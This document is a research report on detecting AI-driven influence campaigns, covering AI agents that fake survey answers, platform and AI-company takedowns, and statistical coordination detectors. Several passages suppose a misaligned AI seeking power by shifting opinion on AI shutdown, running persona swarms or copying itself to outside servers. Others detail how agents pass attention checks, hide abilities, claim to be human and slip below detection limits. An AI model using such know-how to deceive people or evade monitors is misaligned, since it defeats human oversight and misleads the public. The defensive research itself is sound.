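Surveys can't reliably measure a change in opinion unless someone asked about the subject before the change began. If a campaign spent a year building sympathy for giving AI systems control of their own bank accounts, there might be no earlier figure to compare with. Asking people later whether they had changed their minds would help little, because people often misremember what they used to think.

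Open questions, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", can pick up some changes that fixed questions miss, because respondents choose the subject. But a view can spread widely before many people name its subject as the country's most important problem. It is better to choose the attitudes that a power-seeking AI would most want to change, such as support for the power to shut down AI systems, and start tracking them now. The list has to be limited because each added question increases the chance of a false alarm.

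Existing surveys were designed for other purposes and differ greatly in size and frequency. The table gives approximate figures. Its last column uses the formulas above, without weighting, and assumes that every panel member takes part both times.

| Survey | Design | How often | People | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | Fresh samples | Every two years | 3,000 | 3.6 points |
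| American National Election Studies | Mostly fresh samples | Presidential elections | 5,000 | 2.8 points |
| Pew's American Trends Panel | Panel recruited from random addresses | Monthly or more often | 10,000 | 0.9 points |
| British Election Study Internet Panel | Panel of volunteers | Usually one or more waves a year | 30,000 | 0.5 points |

The General Social Survey has tracked some attitudes since 1972, so it is useful for identifying long-term trends. It is too infrequent to give timely warning, because a campaign could start, succeed and end between two waves. Pew surveys its panel often enough, but it covers many subjects and rarely repeats a question from one month to the next. The British panel is in theory the most sensitive of the four, but its members volunteered, and fake respondents can enter volunteer panels more easily than other kinds.

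### AI agents that answer surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *PNAS*) describes a program that completes online surveys by itself. The program gives a language model an invented identity, including an age, income, education and party. It stores its answers to keep later ones consistent, and it can imitate human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless people and simple bots. It also hid its abilities by nearly always declining tasks that few people can manage, such as reciting the Constitution.

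A short instruction to favor one party skewed the results. The share of these artificial respondents who backed the Republican in a hypothetical 2028 election went from 38% to 97% under a pro-Republican instruction, and to 1% under a pro-Democratic one. Their reported party loyalties stayed roughly the same, so a pollster who checked only the sample's political balance would have missed the manipulation. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the final week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents, at about five cents per completed survey, would have changed which candidate was ahead.

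In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood tested only the easy part, which is whether an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it a link. They say it is harder for an agent to remain in a managed panel, where it would need a credible account history and would have to pass checks on devices, identity and unusual patterns across many surveys. Westwood did not test this and, to prevent misuse, withheld the code that submits answers. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

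Prolific also funded a study of how common AI respondents are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders test the detector.

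The best independent estimate comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to measure how often each test wrongly flags a human. Several tests were useless because many real people failed them. The five best tests together flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial AI agent that had only basic instructions. They then ran the survey on seven platforms, where the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. Some of those who failed were probably people pasting in text or looking up answers.

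The tests caught all six agents designed by experts who had not seen the tests. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practice on them, passed every test it attempted. Zhang and colleagues find its cost somewhat reassuring, because running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. But AI costs are falling fast, as Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that freely downloadable agents running on the researchers' own computer could complete a survey for the price of the electricity.

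The cost of faking respondents deters only people who do it for the survey payment. Suppose real support for the shutdown law rises from 50% to 53%, and an operator wants to hide the increase. If 57 of the next 1,000 respondents were fakes who all opposed the law, the poll would again show 50%. At $6.23 each, the fakes would cost about $355. Getting that many accounts into the sample would be harder than paying for them.

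### Can pollsters keep the fakes out?

In August 2026, the Pew Research Center published *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), which compares three ways to screen out bogus respondents, using a 2024 volunteer survey of 11,114 people. Mercer reports that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method solved the problem. Matching respondents to voter records increased the error because it removed real people.

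Evidence is mixed on whether written answers can reveal AI agents. Rilla and colleagues tested nine agents and found that open-ended answers distinguished them from people better than clicks, timing or ratings did. But Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors did little better than chance on agents that imitated a whole person. These findings are compatible because Rilla and colleagues compared each agent's typical answers with people's, while a detector has to judge one respondent at a time. Agents may therefore be easier to recognize in groups than individually. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest watching for answers that become more alike across a survey, which could reveal a growing number of agents even when each answer looks normal.

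Surveys can't rely much on AI agents to disclose that they are AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people, but when Westwood instructed a model to act human, it claimed to be human every time.

Real people who use chatbots to answer survey questions are a separate problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. If people let an assistant write their opinions, a misaligned AI could bias a poll without persuading anyone or creating fake accounts.

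### What this means for surveys as an alarm

Fake respondents can make opinion appear to shift when it hasn't, or hide a real shift. Panels are especially vulnerable once fakes get in, because they can detect smaller shifts than fresh samples can. In a panel of 1,000, 28 fake members who switched from opposing a law to supporting it would produce a 2.8-point shift, which the panel would usually detect. To fake a 6.3-point rise between two fresh samples, an operator would need about 125 fakes in the second one.

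AI agents that answer surveys may distort the results on attitudes toward AI even when nobody tells them to. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the AI-detection tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. If agents became more common from one year to the next, a poll could show rising public sympathy for AI that no actual person felt. Someone watching for a misaligned AI's bid for power would be looking for this kind of shift.

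An operator can also invent a poll. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 that it had been fabricating data. The New York Times and other major outlets had included the firm's numbers in their collections of polls, and AI chatbots had used them in answers about 15 midterm races. The aggregator FiftyPlusOne exposed the firm after examining its raw data, so requiring pollsters to share their raw data is a useful defense.

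Surveys are safest when the pollster chooses the respondents. An AI agent can't volunteer for a survey that recruits from a random list of addresses, although a person who receives an invitation could still hand the task to an AI. Druckman and colleagues consider the risk almost nonexistent in face-to-face interviews. Such interviews are also the slowest and most expensive kind of survey, so a practical warning system might combine a monthly panel recruited by address with occasional face-to-face checks. If volunteer polls swung sharply while the address-based panel didn't, the most likely explanation would be fake respondents or a change in who was answering. If both moved together, opinion would probably have changed, and investigators would still have to find out why.

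## How do platforms and AI companies find covert campaigns?

Social media platforms find covert campaigns mainly by tracing hidden links among accounts, while AI companies examine what operators ask chatbots to do. Both can catch a campaign before it changes anyone's mind, which surveys can't do. But they rarely learn whether a campaign changed opinion, and AI companies can't see requests to models that operators run on their own machines.

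### From the first lead to the takedown

The first lead often comes from outside the platform. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter learned of several networks that posted about that year's elections. Another company tipped Twitter off about one, government partners flagged a second, and the security firm Mandiant had already written about a third. Platforms also look for leads themselves. Meta, for example, checks whether networks it has removed have returned, because their operators often try to come back.

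Investigators then look for other accounts under the same control. Suppose Meta gets a tip about a fake nurse in Ohio. Its login records might show that the phone used for her account also runs eleven others, whose supposed owners live in eleven other cities, and that one of those accounts buys ads with the same card as three Facebook Pages. The investigators then repeat the search from each new account and Page. A shared internet address proves little by itself, because thousands of customers of one mobile network can have the same one. A shared phone is stronger evidence, since people in twelve cities are unlikely to use the same device.

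Careful operators try not to leave such links. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes Iranian operators who posed as American activists and students and hid their location by connecting only through US and Canadian servers. Another Iranian network kept separate staff and devices for each of its fake news brands. Coordinated activity can still expose accounts. Ahead of Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network renamed a set of dormant Facebook Pages simultaneously, just before its campaign began. Some of the Pages had earlier posted real news to look authentic.

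Human investigators have to rule out innocent explanations. In a collection of essays by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes 940 accounts that Twitter linked to the Chinese government in 2019. Some had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment, then switched all at once to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. The accounts claimed locations around the world but posted during working hours in Beijing. Twitter's private records showed that some had connected from unblocked IP addresses in mainland China, which hinted at official involvement because the government blocks Twitter for ordinary users. Wallis's team suspected that someone working for the government had bought the accounts from spammers.

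Finding the accounts is easier than finding out who ordered the campaign. Skilled operators can fake the technical signs of their location, and even knowing their true location does not identify the sponsor. Meta traced one network to France and Spain, where it found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russians.

After a takedown, Meta publishes a summary and shares identifying details, such as web addresses, with other companies and researchers. This rarely stops a determined operator. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first exposed in 2022, went quiet for more than a month in early 2026, then came back with ads aimed at Hungary. Meta says it typically blocks Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them.

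Every network in Meta's report used generative AI in some way. One commercial operation in Israel had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, including clusters that automatically wrote relevant comments to make its main accounts look popular. Meta still considers its detection methods effective, because even operators who use AI have trouble hiding all the behavioral and technical signals. The evidence is one-sided, since Meta can report only on the networks it caught.

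A misaligned AI that ran fake accounts would also need servers, phone numbers and perhaps a way to pay for ads, and investigators can use any of these to link accounts. But it wouldn't work regular hours, and it could easily give every persona a different daily routine.

### What outsiders can add

A platform sees only what happens on its own service. Outside researchers lack its login and device records, but they can follow a campaign from one platform to another. In 2022, Twitter and Meta removed a set of accounts that promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia, and gave part of the data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Their report, *Unheard Voice*, traced the activity to five other platforms and found a series of campaigns over almost five years.

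Outside researchers can also test a platform's conclusions. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes this work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and coordinated operations between 2019 and 2024. The researchers found additional evidence that sometimes supported a platform's account of who was responsible and sometimes did not. DiResta helped lead this research, so she is defending her own work, but *Unheard Voice* supports her claim that the observatory also exposed operations that served American interests.

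### The view from inside AI companies

An AI company can sometimes see a campaign while its operators are still planning it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. The operators asked for articles and fake biographies, as well as staff contracts, lists of targets and software to manage accounts. Anthropic can't see what operators do with this material outside Claude, so it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to find out.

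A single request often looks innocent, because journalists and students also ask chatbots to polish articles about Ukraine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns of behavior across many interactions. One operator in Bangladesh made requests in a repeated format that was far more suspicious than any one story. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program called "fake_news_3.py", which requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time.

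Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenters on X promoted them. The sites looked independent but shared hosting, and on one day several published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Most of the articles drew little visible response.

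Another operation reached a real audience because it had a radio station. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast them daily as the work of a local station. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that studies Russian operations. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator had it attribute the claims to anonymous sources.

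Operators also reveal themselves when they use chatbots for office work. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that it called Dark Clark. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posted about American data centers and asked for help with similar reports, which discussed how they kept their work secret.

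Dark Clark's front organization, the Social Research Center, would have been hard to detect from its publications, even with a detector of AI-written text. It presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and an invented person named Mia Clark appeared to run it. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's output seemed to be original work by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians.

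In their reports, the operators claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After the story reached Poland, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from the country. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so investigators needed the press coverage to confirm that the hoax had spread. Anthropic had the same problem with a Turkish company that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. The company's own dashboards recorded millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify.

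The Iranian operation in the same OpenAI investigation used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors under seven false names. Small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of the articles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators' batches of social media comments drew little engagement. Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed stories in real media have tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

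AI companies and platforms find more when they share leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Meta followed up on OpenAI's information and removed 24 related accounts and Pages. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute had listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The institute disputed press reports about the case.

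A misaligned AI acting alone would not write reports to a superior, but it might still need records to keep track of what each of its hundreds of lasting personas has said. Anthropic found that human operators already keep instructions and rules for evading detection in files that their AI agents reuse. A developer could look for such files if the misaligned AI ran on its servers and it monitored its own systems as closely as it monitors its customers.

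### Rating how far a campaign spread

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, whose categories describe how far an operation's content traveled. Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* so that investigators could compare operations as soon as they found them, using evidence that others could check.

| Category | Where the content spread | Example |
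|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Fake residents in a single town's Facebook group (hypothetical) |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | LKM Company's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute |
| Four | Mainstream media | The articles by Iran's fake journalists |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark's school hoax in Peru |
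| Six | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence | A forged document leads a government to ban a charity (hypothetical) |

Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI rated Category Five. One could argue for Category Six, since a school event held because of a forged email is a concrete action, so investigators have some discretion even though the scale uses observable evidence.

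A campaign can rate in a high category even if it has few followers. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three, though only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts. One of the Iranian networks that Meta removed had about 79,400 Instagram followers, but it would rate lower than the institute if its posts had stayed within one community.

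The Breakout Scale also doesn't measure changes in opinion. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents this as an advantage because investigators can use the scale without measuring changes in people's behavior. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral better than it suits others. An AI swarm that spent six months winning the trust of one online community might be very persuasive but never leave Category One.

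### When operators run their own models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If operators run one on their own computers, the developer has no prompts to read or account to ban. The autonomous campaigns that The New York Times uncovered ran on Chinese open-weight models, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

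The New York Times reported that one of these firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 AI-powered accounts to manipulate debate before Israel's elections, with posts both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and says it was studying how people could misuse poorly protected models. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of them worked, and the agents had little success boosting engagement.

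If Sellek's figures are right, the company had more trouble getting working accounts than getting AI to run them. So platforms can still detect and obstruct a campaign that AI companies can't see, but they wouldn't have the plans and work reports that make it easier to identify a sponsor. The published cases probably overrepresent careless operators, because anyone who reads OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports can see that a private model would hide a campaign from AI companies. A misaligned AI that copied itself onto outside computers would have the same advantage.

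### Effort is not impact

In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six fake networks that had posted about the US midterm elections. It had found technical links to China for three of them and to Iran for the other three. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. DiResta and colleagues concluded that the networks had attracted little engagement and that real Americans dominated the conversations the networks tried to join. DiResta now cites them as a reminder that evidence of a campaign's effort doesn't show that it had an impact.

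The networks varied widely around this average. One Iranian network had only 16 accounts and 24,579 tweets but got about 1.36 million likes, or 55 per tweet. Another network had five accounts. Most did little, but one, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive advocacy group. It had only 2,244 followers, yet a candidate for a county office in Texas shared its endorsement, and a Washington television station quoted its tweet about a voting-rights event. That coverage would arguably put it in Category Four of the Breakout Scale.

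Likes are also a poor measure of readership. People read many posts that they don't like or share, and the 84% may include retweets, which normally show no likes because Twitter credits those likes to the original post. Fake accounts can also inflate the count by liking each other's posts. Viewing records would better show how many people a network reached, but only the platform has them.

Even perfect records of who saw a campaign's content would not show whether it changed anyone's mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess influence rigorously only by comparing people's behavior with how they would probably have behaved without the campaign. By that standard, takedown reports almost never demonstrate influence. They can still help someone who has noticed a shift in opinion, because they identify which subjects a network promoted, when, and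 to whom.

### Who can check the companies now?

Outside scrutiny of platforms has declined since Twitter released those six datasets. Elon Musk bought the company the next day, and in 2023 it ended the free data access that many academics had used. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024 and replaced it with a library that researchers must apply to use. DiResta says X had largely left the industry's system for sharing information about influence networks by early 2024. The Stanford researchers found that accounts Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X.

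The Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff and stopped its election work in 2024. DiResta blames political pressure, but Stanford denied that outside pressure was the reason and cited funding difficulties. In August 2026, X announced its first public takedown in years but gave few details that outsiders could check.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers another way to get data. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator for access to the internal data of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern a risk to society in the EU, such as the manipulation of elections. The company can ask the regulator to change a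 request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

A separate provision requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access, without undue delay, to data that is already public. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access. These rules could let researchers compare a platform's reports with its records. But applying takes time, so the rules are better suited to studying a past campaign than to stopping one in its final week.

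Broader access also reduces privacy. In 2020, Twitter released data on 23,750 accounts from another Chinese operation but held back about 150,000 hacked or stolen ones because they had belonged to real people. The problem is harder for AI companies because chatbot logs can contain medical questions and private confessions. The companies publish the web addresses and account names they uncover, but outsiders mostly have to trust their description of the conversations.

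### Free speech

Critics fear this work lets governments suppress lawful speech indirectly. An official who can't order a platform to delete a post might send a complaint to researchers, who then forward it to the platform. Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, has accused the State Department's former Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" through the Election Integrity Partnership during the 2020 election. The Stanford observatory started the partnership, and DiResta helped run it.

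DiResta replies that the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and that none asked for anyone to be censored. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and the platforms made their own decisions. This answers the accusation about the center well, but the objection is broader. The partnership also reported misleading posts by Americans, and a platform that fears regulation may treat even a polite report as an order. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a related lawsuit because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the harm they complained of, so it did not decide when such contacts become unconstitutional.

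Investigators can also mistake real people for a covert network. Jackson and colleagues warn that such errors could lead platforms to censor authentic users, or governments to retaliate against the wrong country. Meta says it judges only whether a network deceives people about who is behind it, regardless of its politics or whether it is foreign or domestic. This protects unpopular opinions better than a rule against false content would. Errors are still possible, because volunteers in a campaign office may share computers, post the same slogan and use false names to avoid harassment.

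Rogers prefers exposure and counterspeech (open replies to propaganda) to censorship. DiResta agrees, but points out that exposing foreign networks was much of what the Stanford observatory did. Exposure can also do harm if it leaves out how small a network was. DiResta notes that after 2016, some on the left were too quick to dismiss genuine disagreement as the work of "Russian bots." A company that exposes a network could reduce this danger by publishing how many people saw the network's posts and what share of the wider conversation it produced.

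## Can coordinated accounts be found when AI writes every post?

Investigators can still find coordinated accounts if the accounts push their message often. In the most relevant test so far, software that compares the meaning of posts found every planted campaign whose channels repeated a claim four times a day, even when an AI had reworded or translated each post. When the channels made a vague claim only once a day, the ten channels ranked most suspicious usually included one campaign channel or none. Methods that look for copied text, shared links or simultaneous posting found only the campaigns that left those traces.

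### Linking accounts that behave alike

A well-made fake account can look ordinary when an investigator examines it on its own, and AI makes such accounts easier to produce. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang and Lin, 2026) reports that conventional bot detectors are less accurate on accounts run by language models. But investigators can still detect a group of fake accounts if its members behave more alike than strangers would.

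Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this idea into a method that much later work builds on. They chose a kind of behavior, such as which posts an account retweets, which images it uses or the order of its hashtags. They recorded that behavior for every account and linked accounts with similar records. Then they removed the weaker links and examined the remaining clusters. The resulting graph, called a coordination network, links accounts whose behavior is more alike than independent activity would explain. Their five case studies found such networks on Twitter, including some active around US elections, the Hong Kong protests and the Syrian civil war.

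The strength of a link has to allow for how much each account posts. One way to do this is to use the weight

c/√(n₁n₂)

where c is the number of matches between the two accounts' posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of posts from each account. Suppose two supposed residents of a town have posted 40 times each, with 12 matches. Their link has a weight of 12/√(40 × 40), or 0.3. Two news outlets have posted 400 and 900 times, with 60 matches because they cover the same events. Their weight is 60/√(400 × 900), or 0.1. The outlets have five times as many matches, but the residents' link is three times as strong because they have so much more of their output in common.

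The method also needs a rule for which links to keep. In some of their case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1%. A rule like this always leaves some links, even among unrelated accounts. The researchers left a formal comparison with chance to later work.

### What chance predicts

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, made that comparison. Two of them had also worked on the 2021 study. Their method starts from a list of which account shared which hashtag, link or post. It then shuffles the items among the accounts, so that each account shares as much as before and each item stays as popular, but who shares what is random. Comparing the shuffled accounts shows how similar two equally busy strangers would look. (To save computing time, the researchers approximated the shuffling with 100,000 random draws for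 each combination of activity levels.)

Correcting for chance can change whether a pair of accounts looks coordinated. In a Cuban operation on Twitter, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A match that close would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair. Two accounts that have each used 500 hashtags typically score above 0.9 by chance, because both have used most of the popular ones.

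Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that Twitter had already identified. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen covert account gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 means every covert account outranks every ordinary one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best version of the method averaged 0.75, but results ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the ordinary accounts usually looked more coordinated than the covert ones.

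Even these figures leave out the accounts that post least. The method requires at least ten suitable posts from an account, among other conditions, and only about half of the operations' 9,822 accounts qualified. An account that posts very little doesn't provide enough evidence for any comparison with chance.

### When a group is too small to find

Small groups are difficult for a similar reason. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculated when a coordinated group is undetectable even in principle. Imagine scoring every pair of accounts for suspicious similarity, on a scale where ordinary pairs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If k of the n accounts are coordinating, the pairs within that group have a higher average, which is the strength of the signal. For small groups, no test is reliable if the signal is weaker than about

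√(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, a coordinated group of 100 cannot be reliably detected if its signal is below about 0.3. For a group of ten, the limit is about 1.2, four times as high. The larger group is easier to find because it contains 4,950 pairs of accounts, while the smaller one contains only 45. Below these limits, the probabilities of a false alarm and of missing a real group add up to at least 34%, whatever test the investigator uses. The calculation assumes a single group and independent pairs, so it gives only a rough idea of what is possible on a real platform.

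An AI swarm with ten personas in each of many communities might therefore go unnoticed by anyone who examined one community at a time. Someone who could connect the personas across communities, such as a platform with login records, would have a much larger group to look for.

Combining several signals also helps. Four independent signals of equal strength, such as hashtags, links, replies and reposts, would halve the limit. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, tested one such combination on 26 known operations. They built separate networks for retweets, hashtags, mentions and links, gave more weight to actions that were close together in time, and searched for clusters across all four. Methods that used a single signal did well only if the campaign used that signal, and one that counted shared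 retweets failed on the Iranian campaigns. Of 20 methods, the combination had the best average rank on a measure that rewards large, accurate clusters. A method based on synchronized mentions was close behind on that measure and did slightly better across all the measures.

### Planting campaigns in real data

Most of these operations predate the widespread use of language models, and investigators knew about them because a platform had caught them. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) addressed both problems by creating campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers and can forward each other's posts. The messages dated from March to August 2025, and about a fifth concerned the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. The researchers then added artificial channels to this dataset,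 so they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign. They posted nothing on Telegram itself.

A typical campaign had ten channels. A language model wrote each channel's posts in the style of a real one, including ten ordinary posts a day about the news. The channels also pushed fictional claims, for example that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. In some campaigns, all the channels posted the same text. In others, each channel paraphrased the claim, half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, or each channel restated the claim in its own persona's voice. The researchers also varied the timing, the number of channels, the use of links and how busy the real channels were. They tested 20 combinations and generated each three times.

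They compared five detectors, which looked for:

- identical text;
- shared links;
- posts published at the same moments more often than the channels' activity would predict;
- similar wording;
- semantic similarity, meaning closeness of meaning between two texts, measured by comparing numerical representations of them.

The semantic detector could match a Russian post with an English one because its model gives a sentence and its translation similar numbers. For the detectors that match pairs of posts, the researchers first tried raw counts, but large news channels ranked above the campaign. They then weighted each link by c/√(n₁n₂) and scored each channel by the sum of its five strongest links.

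The table shows the AUC of each detector on seven of the 20 campaigns. Unless noted otherwise, each campaign used ten channels, and each channel made four link-free campaign posts a day.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, posted hours apart | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
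| The same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, only five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, hours apart | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases of vague claims, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Personas making vague claims, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first three detectors each worked almost perfectly on one kind of campaign and were useless on the rest. The identical-text detector did slightly worse than chance on paraphrased campaigns, probably because real news channels often publish identical text. The wording detector did better, but performed poorly on small campaigns.

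The semantic detector found every campaign that made four posts per channel per day, with an AUC of 1.00 regardless of style, language, timing or size. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could escape detectors that rely on suspicious similarity between accounts. These results support this warning for similarity in copied text and timing. However, accounts that promote the same claim must express roughly the same idea, and a detector can measure that similarity in meaning.

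The artificial campaigns may have been easier to find than real ones. The model based the channels' ordinary posts on the same day's headlines, mostly from Russian state media, so even those posts may have been unusually alike. The channels also stuck to one plan for two weeks, whereas a real operator might adapt. On the other hand, the detectors used only public posts, and a platform could combine their results with its private records.

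### A good AUC and a useless list

For the quietest persona campaign, the semantic detector's AUC was 0.87, which means that a campaign channel outranked 87% of the 195 real channels on average. The other 13%, about 25 real channels, ranked above it, and that is more than enough to fill the top of the list.

An analyst with time to check ten channels cares more about precision, the share of flagged channels that belong to the campaign. Among the ten highest-scoring channels, precision was 0.03, or about one correct channel in every three lists of ten. For the paraphrase campaign with one post a day, precision was 0.10, even though the AUC was 0.94.

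A rough calculation suggests why the number of posts matters. Suppose each campaign post matches one post on every other campaign channel. If a channel makes four campaign posts and ten ordinary ones a day, each of its links has a weight of 4/14, or 0.29, and its five strongest links total about 1.4. With only one campaign post a day, each link has a weight of 1/11, or 0.09, and the total falls to about 0.45. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis scored real channels for a week with no planted campaign, the median score was 0.14, but a tenth of them scored above 0.44. A campaign making one post a day per channel would therefore be no more repetitive than the most repetitive real channels.

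The analyst could flag more channels to catch more of a campaign. To recover 80% of the quietest persona campaign's channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the organic ones. That is about 32 organic channels and eight campaign channels, so one flag in five would be correct. For campaigns with four posts a day, the detector flagged at most 0.3% of organic channels, which is less than one channel.

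Even the one-in-five figure overstates how well the method would work in practice, because about 5% of the channels in the test belonged to the campaign. If the same ten channels were hidden among 2,000 real ones, the method would correctly flag eight and wrongly flag about 330. The researchers also set the threshold knowing which channels belonged to the campaign. An analyst looking for an unknown campaign can't tell which threshold would find 80% of it.

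### Whose channels get flagged

The errors were concentrated in certain political communities. When the semantic detector's threshold was low enough to recover 80% of the quietest persona campaign, it wrongly flagged 30% of channels about alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those that collect public reports about wars, and 27% of Iran-aligned channels. It also wrongly flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels and 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, but no Israeli ones.

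The wording detector had a different bias. During the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), compared with 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact percentages would probably change in a larger sample.

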